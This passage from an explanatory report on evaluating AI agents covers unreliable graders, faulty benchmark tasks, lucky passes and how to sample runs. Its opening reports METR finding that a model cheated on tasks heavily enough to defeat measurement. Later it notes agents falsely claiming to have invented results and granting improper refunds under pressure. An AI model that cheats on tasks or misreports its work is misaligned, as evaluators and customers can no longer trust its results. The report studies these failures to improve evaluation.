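METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A run in which the agent cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task properly. Counting such runs as either failures or successes means assuming an answer. Leaving them out avoids that assumption but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

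The most cautious of the three figures for predicting performance on work that offers no such shortcuts is 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Even that figure could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

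The rate of cheating may also differ between a test and real use. METR believes it depends partly on the agent's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so a company can't assume the rate from a benchmark applies to its own work.

### Checks that miss failures

An agent that doesn't cheat can also fail a task and still be marked as passing, because the grader doesn't check the part of the run that went wrong. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) measured how much a grader misses when it reads only what the agent tells the customer. The benchmark, developed at the software company Salesforce, has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel and payments. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the agent's actions and their order, what it tells the customer, what the company's records contain at the end, and what the agent must not do. A run is a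 strict success only if it passes every check.

For the four agents in this comparison, grading only the replies overstated strict success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which led the benchmark, would have scored 94.4% on its replies alone but had a strict success rate of 83.6%.

That gap overstates how many false successes a careful reader would have missed. In total, 153 of the tasks have no check on the reply, and the comparison counts all of them as passed at the reply-only stage. Someone reading those conversations might have noticed some of the failures. Most tasks also require particular tool calls, so an agent could fail the strict test by using a valid method that the designers hadn't listed.

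Checks on an agent's replies and actions can miss some failures. In one run, an agent took a customer's payment of $15.50, sent a receipt and awarded 155 loyalty points. The simulated customer then pressed for details that the tools hadn't returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result, and later ran the checkout again. It had taken the required actions in the right order and told the customer the right number of points, so those checks passed. The run was marked as a failure only because the customer's balance was 310 points instead of 155.

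Checking that the agent did nothing forbidden isn't enough either, because an agent can follow the rules without doing what the customer asked. On the 165 tasks with at least one such check, agents avoided every forbidden action or change in 91.2% of runs but fully succeeded in only 66.8%.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests can also miss problems. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for SWE-Bench-Verified, and 265 of them had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into their project, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

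Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, success rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automated tests, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass those tests.

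The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many rejections were for functional errors. Patches with such errors are false successes by any standard. A patch that fixes the bug but ignores the project's style succeeds at a narrower task than the maintainers wanted. Whether it counts as a false success depends on what the company needs from the agent.

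The tests seldom rejected a correct patch. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

The figure of one half may not apply to current agents, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also didn't get a chance to revise their work after a review, which human developers usually get. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

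### Faulty tasks

A faulty task can make a good agent look consistently bad. If the answer key for a certain kind of request is wrong, an agent could handle the request correctly in every run and still be scored as failing. An airline that relied on those scores might send all such requests to human staff.

Kirgis and colleagues found many such faults in the 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*, using logs from 13 agents. They first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They then used language models to compare the logs with the airline's policy and the answer key, and checked each task by hand.

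Of the 50 tasks, 25 were judged faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

Average pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row on the same task, rose from 20.8% to 40.0% for the same agents when the researchers excluded the faulty tasks. These figures imply an average pass^5 of 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so including them was almost the same as adding 25 automatic failures.

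The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers were looking for false failures and told the language models to skip any run that the grader had passed. A faulty answer key can also produce false successes, since an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation will pass if the key requires it. Deciding which tasks are faulty also takes judgement. An earlier review by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were among the 25.

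The researchers then studied how agents respond to pressure in the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. A language model searched the logs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

That difference matters to an airline, whose customers may push harder than the simulated ones once they learn that pushing works. The exact ratio is uncertain, because it comes from 13 tasks and a language model's reading of the logs. The grader should have failed most of these runs already, since an improper refund changes the database. Payment records could show which agent gave the money away, but only the conversation would show that it did so under pressure.

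### How well automated judges find errors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly better than GPT-5 at screening the *τ-bench* tasks for faults. It found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged nine sound ones.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on 400 logs from a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent had handled 100 cases correctly, and the other 300 logs each contained one deliberate fault. In the first test, the judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Some faults left the reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often because the text it was given was the same.

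When the same model was given the whole log and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply against the log. In 50 logs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented statement to its reply, such as a claim that it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the log. The model caught only nine of these statements, eight of which had the same wording.

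The judge's instructions affected how many faults it caught, as did the evidence it saw. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it caught 69% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, down from 100%.

These results come from small models and artificial faults, and detection was worse on natural faults. The 14-billion-parameter model also worked as the support agent in 60 cases. A rule-based checker found failures in 13, and the judge caught six of those. A smaller model was useless as a judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 artificial logs.

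Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared automated graders with human judgements. The agents operate websites, and the graders decide from screenshots and other records whether the user got what they asked for. The researchers built one of the graders, the Universal Verifier, which writes its criteria before seeing the run and then looks for the screenshots relevant to each one. The table's last column is calculated from the published error rates.

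| Runs | Grader | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Share of its passes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (140) | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 69% |
| | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 80% |
| | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 99% |
| Second set (106) | WebVoyager | 60% | 12% | 22% |
| | WebJudge | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| | Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% | 62% |

The second set is the fairer test of the Universal Verifier, because its designers had used the first set while developing it. On the second set, it passed 8% of the failed runs, but more than a third of its passes were false. People judged that the agent had succeeded in only about 17 of the 106 runs, so passing 8% of the failures produced about seven false successes, compared with about 12 real ones. How far an evaluator can trust a pass therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the grader's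 error rates.

Giving a grader a stronger model can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Rosset and colleagues replaced the model in the WebVoyager grader with a newer one, the share of failed runs it passed in the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it failed rose from 24% to 44%.

The human judgements were imperfect too, so none of these comparisons has a flawless standard. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the people who labelled the second set reversed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. The verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and it can save them work.

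### What a better final check can catch

A better check of the final result would catch many of these errors without a log. The second checkout, for example, left a wrong balance. A patch that breaks other code would fail a test that covers that code. Even the invented cancellation would be caught if the grader compared the reply with the company's records.

An evaluator can't tell from the finished code whether an agent worked out a fix or copied it from a later version, because the code may be identical. The evaluator can remove the later version and run the task again, but usually has to read a log to learn that agents were using it. An evaluator also needs a record of the agent's steps to find a refund issued without an eligibility check, but doesn't always need a language model to read it. In Mohammadi's test, a program with eight fixed rules caught every skipped eligibility check and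 raised no false alarms on the correct runs.

If a task is faulty, a stricter check could make matters worse by enforcing the wrong answer more rigorously. Banerjee and colleagues ran a reference solution for each of their tasks to confirm that the required result was possible. This can expose a broken tool, but not an answer key that contradicts the policy. To find that error, someone has to compare the key with the policy, and can start with tasks where the log shows a capable agent following the policy and still failing.

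## Whether the quality of the process predicts later success

Suppose an airline confirms that an agent rebooked a flight correctly, but the log shows that the agent repeated the same failing tool call four times and never reread the fare rules. Most people would expect this agent to be less reliable in future than one that worked neatly. They would be right only if agents that succeed neatly are more likely to succeed again than agents that succeed messily.

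### Three different claims

Process quality may be related to success in three ways. Careful runs may pass more often than careless ones. The agent may work most carefully on the tasks it usually passes. Or the log of one passing run may help predict whether the next attempt will pass. Only the third relationship would help the airline decide what to expect.

Careful runs can pass more often even when the log of a passing run does not help predict whether the agent will succeed on later runs. This would happen in the earlier rebooking example if the agent chose at random between the sound and the fragile method on each run.

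A new run starts from the beginning, so its chance of success is the agent's success probability p on that task, regardless of how the earlier run went. The earlier run's log can therefore improve the forecast only if it contains information about p. For that to be true of successful runs, their logs would have to look different on tasks with a high p than on tasks with a low p.

### Lucky passes in coding runs

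*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *lucky pass* for a run that produces a correct patch by a weak process, such as retrying blindly or not checking the fix. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks. Forty-seven of the tasks had at least five passing runs, which the researchers considered enough for a reference. These 47 tasks had 1,815 runs in total, of which 1,136 passed.

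Their software first sorts each step into exploring the code, changing it, verifying the change, or bookkeeping. It then merges passing runs of the same task into a graph, where steps that several runs share form a common path and different solutions branch off. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100 against a graph that leaves that run out:

quality = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × workflow + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

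Coverage is the share of steps on the closest successful path that also appear in the run. Coherence is high if the agent moves from exploring to changing to verifying, and low if it backtracks or retries. The next three terms compare the run's kinds of activity, their order, and the order of individual steps with those of the reference. The outcome term is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, which adds ten points to the score of every passing run.

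A pass counts as lucky if it scores below 47, which means below 37 without those ten points. Of the 1,136 passes, 122 (10.7%) were lucky. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers took it from a different score that they had tuned on a pilot. When they rebuilt the graphs from five passes each, leaving out runs by the model they were scoring, the lucky share was 8.3%.

| | Runs that passed | Average score of passes | Lucky share of passes |
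|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |

Models with cleaner passes didn't reliably pass more often. GPT-4o had the third-cleanest passes but the lowest pass rate. Across the eight models, the correlation between pass rate and the average score of passes was about 0.36, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

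Sahoo and colleagues used the other score, which has no outcome term, to test whether process quality is associated with success in the same run. A randomly chosen pass outscored a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This modest separation is partly due to the design. The researchers had chosen the weights to separate passes from failures in the pilot, and the graphs contain only passing runs, so a high score partly means that a run resembles other successes.

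Some signs of a weak process were barely related to whether a run passed. Blind retries, for example, appeared in 46% of passing runs and 45% of failing runs. They were slightly more common in the best-scoring passes than in the lucky ones, but when they occurred in a lucky pass, they wasted about four times as many steps.

### Why a lucky pass may still repeat

Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 77 of the lucky passes (63.1%), and 17 tasks had none. Something about those ten tasks, and not only the agents' working habits, must therefore help explain the low scores.

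A task from the Requests software library produced 16 lucky passes, more than any other task. The researchers report that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but passed without editing the source code, and that GPT-4.1 passed with no edits at all. Either the logs are missing edits, or the tests accepted unfixed code. If the tests accept unfixed code, these passes are false successes that could still repeat on every run.

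Opus 4.6 had six lucky passes on one scikit-learn task, each with a short fix and no verification. The model averaged about five runs per task, so these were probably most or all of its attempts. Skipping the tests is bad practice, but the agent seems to have succeeded on this task every time or nearly every time.

A good solution can also score low because it is unusual. GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, then fixed it and verified the fix, but its pass counted as lucky because it took a different approach from the reference runs. Sahoo and colleagues put 15 of the 122 lucky passes in this category. Without them, the lucky share falls to 9.4%.

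The researchers report one result that bears on success across runs. A task's failure rate had a correlation of 0.00 with the average score of its passing runs. With 47 tasks, this result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction. It also combines all eight models, so it could hide a tendency for each model to work messily on the tasks it often fails. Still, it doesn't support the idea that agents are less reliable on tasks where their passes are messy.

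### Process and success in other kinds of work

Process quality is also linked to success in the same run outside coding. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 320 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and law, with more than 16,000 runs in total. A language model scored each turn on whether it served the goal, avoided waste, used the available information and checked its results. These process scores correlated with task success at 0.466, so they account for about 22% of its variation. On average, successful runs scored 0.945 standard deviations higher than unsuccessful ones. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a successful run would outscore an unsuccessful one about 75% of the time, close to the 77% for coding.

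Wu and colleagues argue that lucky successes are unlikely to hold up over repeated trials. The correlation of 0.466 can't establish this because it describes runs already made. Their passing rule requires both an adequate result and an adequate process score, and they report that it filters out 21.2% of passes as lucky. Because a messy run fails by definition under this rule, counting repeated passes can't show whether messy runs lead to fewer real successes.

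They also found that training models on runs selected for good process raised pass@3 by 10 to 19 points compared with training on randomly selected runs. But training changes the agent, so the result doesn't show whether the original agent would have been more likely to repeat a success when its process was good.

AI agents often take detours or get into loops on mobile phone tasks that they complete. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 169 tasks in ten phone apps and mapped the screens that an agent could reach in each app. They used video to check whether each action stayed on a valid route, left it (a detour), or repeated without progress (a loop). Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51%) contained at least one detour or loop. When agents were given detailed instructions, loops appeared in 21% of successes and 65% of failures.

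Agents that recovered from a detour were also more likely to succeed later in the same run. Among comparable runs of the same task, 26% eventually succeeded if the agent returned to a valid route within three actions, compared with 13% if it didn't. This doesn't show that returning caused the success, because agents may recover more easily from small mistakes than from serious ones. The model with the highest success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had the lowest recovery score.

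Human reviewers find errors in successful runs too. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. On τ²-bench, the customer-service test, 8% of steps in successful runs were incorrect, compared with 48% in unsuccessful ones. Across all four benchmarks, the share of incorrect steps in successful runs ranged from 3.8% to 14%. The labelling rule widens the gap between successful and unsuccessful runs, because it also counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect until the agent corrects that mistake.

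### Does consistent behaviour predict correct results?

An evaluator who has several runs of the same task can also check whether the agent works the same way each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and compared the order in which each model used its tools across runs of the same task. Where the sequences were at least 90% similar on average, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less similar. Variation in the details the agent entered into the tools, such as search terms, had no clear link to correctness.

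Much of that gap may come from how the study defined a correct run. A run counted as correct only if it used every tool the task required, so an agent that skipped a required tool in some runs lowered both its consistency and its correctness. Yagubyan also measured consistency and correctness on the same runs. Agents were less consistent on deliberately vague requests, which may also be harder to satisfy, so the gap could reflect the tasks as much as the agents.

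Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a much larger study, does take difficulty into account. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total, and each question required facts from several documents. Models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when they used no more than two different sequences of actions across the ten runs, and 41% to 65% when they used four or more.

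Question difficulty explains much of the link between consistency and correctness. Mehta calls it the main confounder, meaning a factor that affects both. On easy questions, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 percentage points for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a further adjustment for difficulty, consistency still correlated clearly with correctness for Gemini 3 Pro (0.49), weakly for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 (0.16 each), and not at all for Claude. The adjustment may overcorrect slightly, because each model's own results contribute to the measure of difficulty.

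Agents that behaved consistently on hard questions were often wrong. A model behaved consistently on a hard question in 61 cases, and the grader marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" when the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". In the remaining cases, roughly 36, the agent took nearly the same steps each time and reached a wrong answer.

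Agreement between runs can still be useful without an answer key. On questions where three runs gave the same answer, three of the four models were right 87% to 88% of the time, which is 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run. But someone who can grade repeated runs learns more from counting the successes than from comparing how the runs reached their answers.

### Restarting a run from the middle

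All of these studies compare runs that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of a particular step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, an October study, measured that effect directly. They took a run that had failed, replayed its recorded commands up to a chosen step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. The effect of step t is then

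drop at t = chance of success before t − chance of success after t.

If half of the continuations from just before a step succeed, but only a tenth of those from just after it do, the step lowered the agent's chance of success by 40 percentage points. On a failed run, these drops add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, because that chance ends at zero.

The main results come from an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers ran it eight times on each of 150 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks and chose failed runs from the 21 tasks it had passed two to six times. They could use a run only if each replayed command gave the same response as before, as happened in 70 of the 94 they tried. Measuring 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

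Four language models from OpenAI then read the same logs and marked the first mistake in each. The two most similar judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, chose the same step, or both found no mistake, in 52 of 57 runs. No two judges from different model families agreed on more than 21 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 all agreed on only 3. Sol and Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

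Of the 162 marked steps, 107 (66%) did not measurably lower the agent's chance of success. Only 7 marks fell on the step, or within the short stretch, where that chance dropped most. Another 43 came after the point where the researchers had found the run almost certain to fail, so the chance could hardly drop further.

The researchers could have missed small effects. They ran as few as 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, so the standard error of a measured drop can be as large as 18 percentage points. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why judges so rarely found the most damaging step. A human engineer also had trouble. The researchers could check ten of the steps the engineer marked, and five of those had no measurable effect.

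Finding the first mistake is harder than sorting steps into correct and incorrect. The human reviewers in Fan and colleagues' study agreed on 89.1% of step labels, while the study's three language models matched the final labels only 67% to 72% of the time. Reviewers can therefore agree fairly well on whether a step looks wrong, but a score that counts such steps doesn't show whether they made failure more likely.

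The same method could give "lucky" a precise meaning. For example, a successful run would count as lucky if the agent's chance of success had fallen to 10% halfway through. Shen and colleagues showed the judges ten successful runs but didn't continue any of them from the middle. Continuing them would show how close each run came to failing, but a fresh run's chance of success would still be p, the value at the first step.

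### How to test whether clean passes repeat more often

None of the results above shows whether a clean pass is more likely to repeat than a lucky one. To find out, an evaluator could run several agents once on each of many tasks, keep the passes that a careful check confirms, score the logs of those passes, and then run the same tasks again.

Reviewers have to score each log without knowing the model's name or the results of other runs, because a reviewer who knows that an agent usually passes a task may judge its log more kindly. The scoring rule should be final before the new runs begin, and it shouldn't use the outcome or any reference built from the same agent's runs.

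Each agent would then make perhaps ten fresh runs on the same task and ten on altered versions of it. The alterations should break a fragile method but not a sound one. For the airline, that could mean changing a fare rule the agent hadn't reread. A messy agent might do just as well as a careful one on the original task but much worse on the altered versions. That would explain why logs seem informative to people who read them, even if they add little to a forecast when conditions stay the same.

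The analysis has to control for the model and the task, because success rates are higher for strong models and on easy tasks. But comparing only runs by the same model on the same task would remove the effect being studied. The model has a single success probability on that task, so the log of one run can't help predict the result of the next. A better approach is to forecast success from the model's average success rate and other models' results on the task, then test whether adding the process score makes the forecast more accurate on held-out tasks.

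The test would need to be large if lucky passes are as rare as in the coding study. Suppose the chance of repeating a pass is 10 points lower after a lucky pass, and success probabilities vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. With ten fresh runs per pass, an evaluator would need about 60 lucky passes on different tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a tenth of passes are lucky, finding 60 would take about 600 passes. The evaluator would probably need fewer passes when using the full range of scores instead of a single cutoff.

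### What existing data could show

An analyst could already do part of this test with the AgentLens records, which contain an average of 4.8 runs per model on each task. Sahoo and colleagues have published the scores, so the analyst could check whether passing runs with higher scores go with more passes among the same model's other attempts at that task. Those other attempts can stand in for future runs if the agent made them independently and they were not used to produce the score.

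The published scores don't meet that last condition. If a model passes a task often, more of its passes can end up in the reference graph, which tends to raise the score of the pass under review. High scores would then correlate with the model's other successes partly because those successes helped raise the scores. Rebuilding each graph without the model's own runs solves this. Sahoo and colleagues did this to check their model rankings, and scores fell by about two points on average.

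Even with that correction, the result would cover only tasks with at least five passes, which leaves out the hardest ones. It would also depend heavily on the ten tasks that produced most of the lucky passes, so the analyst would have to check that the tests for those tasks detect a fix. The result would not cover altered tasks, because the records contain none.

The phone study does vary the wording of the instructions, since each model attempted every task once with a detailed instruction and once with a concise one. When a model succeeded with the detailed wording, it also succeeded with the concise wording in 426 of 639 cases (67%). When it failed with the detailed wording, it succeeded with the concise wording in 229 of 1,220 cases (19%). Splitting the 639 successes by whether the run included a detour or loop would show whether clean successes carry over to the concise wording more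 often. With only one run per wording, though, the analyst would still have to account for differences between models and tasks.

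## How to sample runs to estimate a failure rate

An airline that can pay for 100 runs wants to know how often its agent will mishandle a customer's request. The failure rate is 1 minus the success rate, so estimating either one gives the other with the same margin of error. The choices the airline makes before the first run largely determine how much it learns.

### Fixing the agent and defining failure

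The evaluator first records the model version, instructions, tools, temperature, and time and token limits, then keeps them fixed until the last run ends. Any tuning should happen beforehand on other tasks, because an agent tuned on the test tasks will probably do better on them than on new ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for evaluators to document each round of tuning and its effect on the results. A provider may update a hosted model partway through the runs. Running the tasks in random order keeps such an update from affecting only one kind of request.

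A wrong database entry is clearly a failure, but the evaluator has to decide how to count a run that times out, a correct refund followed by a false statement to the customer, and a request that the agent hands to human staff. The airline might put hand-offs in a separate category, since they take staff time but don't harm anyone's booking. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a statistical model in which a run can end in any of several categories and the evaluator gives each category a weight. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results may unintentionally favour the agent.

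If a program or a language model does the grading, the Network's guide recommends checking it against human judgements on a representative sample. The evaluator can then correct the recorded success rate by rearranging the earlier formula, where f is the share of failures that the grader passes and e is the share of successes that it fails:

true success rate = (recorded rate − f) / (1 − e − f).

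If f is 15% and e is 10%, the correction changes a recorded rate of 75% to 80%. It also divides the standard error by 0.75, which raises it from 4.8 points to 6.4, even if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats software package, describes calculating statistics directly from a judge's raw scores as common but too risky.

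### Naming the task population and drawing from it

A success rate always refers to some set of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency's summary of a February 2026 report, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, and some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The airline needs the generalized figure because its customers' requests will differ from those in the test.

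The most direct method is to draw requests at random from a recent period, such as the last three months, and build a task from each. Some requests will be hard to turn into tasks, perhaps because people can't agree on the right outcome. These are unlikely to be the easy requests, so the evaluator should record how many they excluded and why.

If an important kind of request is rare, the evaluator can draw extra examples of it, then weight each kind by its real share of requests. Wrong weights can distort the estimate more than any sampling error. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 6,768 reasoning questions and 1,257 coding questions. Claude got about 84% of the reasoning questions and 47% of the coding questions right. Averaging over all the questions gives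 about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The paper's statistical model puts the overall figure midway between the two scores, which the researchers consider intuitive. But neither average is right for a company unless its work has the mix of reasoning and coding which that average assumes. If a tenth of its work is coding, the correct average is about 80%.

### Starting each run clean

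If one run cancels a booking and the database isn't restored, the next run faces a different task. It may fail because the booking is gone, or pass because the first run already did the work. Li and colleagues restored the records before each run of their business benchmark and gave each run its own isolated session with the tools. They warn that repeated-run measures are unreliable if runs share database rows, cached data or side effects.

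Before each run, the evaluator should reset everything the agent can read or change, including files, saved notes and messages. Simultaneous runs can also interfere with each other, for example by using up a shared limit on requests to a tool. The reset should preserve ordinary variation, though. If real customers phrase things differently each time, a simulated customer who always uses the same words makes the agent look more consistent than it will be in use.

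### More tasks or more runs per task?

With 100 runs to spend, the airline could test 100 tasks once each, or five tasks 20 times each. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the average success rate over M randomly drawn tasks with N runs each:

variance = (between-task variance + average p(1 − p)/N) / M.

The between-task variance measures how much the success probability p differs from task to task. The other term, p(1 − p), measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

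In the toy population, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. The between-task variance is therefore 0.0675, and p(1 − p) is 0.16 on every task. The table shows four ways to allocate 100 runs.

| Tasks × runs per task | Variance from differences between tasks | Variance from run-to-run luck | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 4.8 points |
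| 50 × 2 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 5.4 points |
| 20 × 5 | 0.0034 | 0.0016 | 7.1 points |
| 5 × 20 | 0.0135 | 0.0016 | 12.3 points |

Run-to-run luck contributes the same amount in every row, because it depends only on the total number of runs. The contribution from differences between tasks depends on how many tasks the evaluator draws. Spreading the runs over as many tasks as possible therefore gives the best estimate of an average.

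Runs of the same task are not independent evidence about the population. If the evaluator happens to draw a hard task and runs it 20 times, most of those runs will fail, and together they mostly show that this one task is hard. The number of runs on separate tasks that would be equally informative is

MN / (1 + (N − 1) × ICC),

where ICC, the intraclass correlation used earlier for repeated successes, is 0.30 here. A hundred runs on 20 tasks are worth about 46 runs on separate tasks, and a hundred runs on five tasks are worth about 15. Making more runs on the same tasks helps only up to a point. With five tasks, the standard error would still be 11.6 points after a million runs.

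The picture changes if tasks are expensive to build. When a new task costs r times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per task is

√(r × average p(1 − p) / between-task variance).

If building and checking a task costs as much as ten runs, this comes to about five runs per task. With a budget worth 300 runs, the airline could build 20 tasks and run each five times, for a standard error of 7.1 points. Building 27 tasks and running each once would cost about the same but give a standard error of 9.2 points. If the tasks come from an existing benchmark, r is close to zero, and one run per task is best as long as there are unused tasks.

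The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget when choosing how many test items and trials to run, but it doesn't say how. Its guidance excludes agents, because their reliability, software and test environments raise further questions, and refers readers to other documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces one of these, a draft that covers both language models and agents, from setting objectives to reporting results. The draft was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

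### Finding out where the failures are

The evaluator has to run some tasks more than once to find out whether failures are concentrated on certain tasks or scattered across all of them.

A two-stage design can show whether results repeat on the same task, with slightly less precision in the estimated failure rate. The evaluator runs 60 randomly drawn tasks once, then reruns 40 of them, chosen at random regardless of their results. If each task counts equally in the average, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for 100 tasks run once.

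The 40 pairs show how often two runs of the same task disagree. In the toy population, the disagreement rate is 32%. It would be 0% if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, and 45.5% if it had the same chance of success on every task. With 40 pairs, the standard error of the rate is about 7 points, so the sample is too small to distinguish 32% from 45.5% with confidence, but it can reveal large differences between agents. In the studies described earlier, Claude Opus 5's results on business tasks imply a disagreement rate of 8%, and Grok 4.7's on multi-turn banking tasks imply 41%.

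The evaluator could instead use the 40 extra runs to repeat ten tasks four more times each. The standard error of the average would rise to 5.9 points, and the overall disagreement rate would be about as precise as before. But the evaluator would learn much more about those ten tasks, which is useful if someone plans to read the logs to look for a cause.

Repeating only the failed tasks is a good way to learn whether a failure will recur, but the extra runs must stay out of the overall average. In the toy population, suppose the evaluator reruns only the failed tasks, once each, and scores each by the mean of its two results. The average success rate would rise from 35% to 43%, although the agent is the same. The rate rises because a rerun can raise a failed task's score, while tasks that succeeded the first time keep full marks even if they would have failed a second run.

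### Telling two agents apart

Small differences between agents take many more runs to detect than most published comparisons use. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two kinds of agent software, each at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems of SWE-Bench-Verified, for 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst success rates across its ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new agent that beats an old one by two or three points on a single pass may therefore be no better.

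If σ is the standard deviation between sweeps and Δ is the true difference between two agents, then the number of sweeps each agent needs is

2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine sweeps per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Each sweep contains 500 runs, so comparing two agents takes 9,000 runs in the first case and 36,000 in the second. For a one-point difference, the number of sweeps per agent ranges from eight at the lowest σ in the study (0.7) to 51 at the highest (1.8).

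These numbers cover only run-to-run variation, so they show only whether one agent is better on those 500 problems. A company with other problems faces more uncertainty. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems with a σ of 1.5 points, which implies a between-task variance of about 0.11. If the 500 problems were a random draw, the estimate of its average on similar problems would still have a standard error of about 1.5 points, even after unlimited sweeps.

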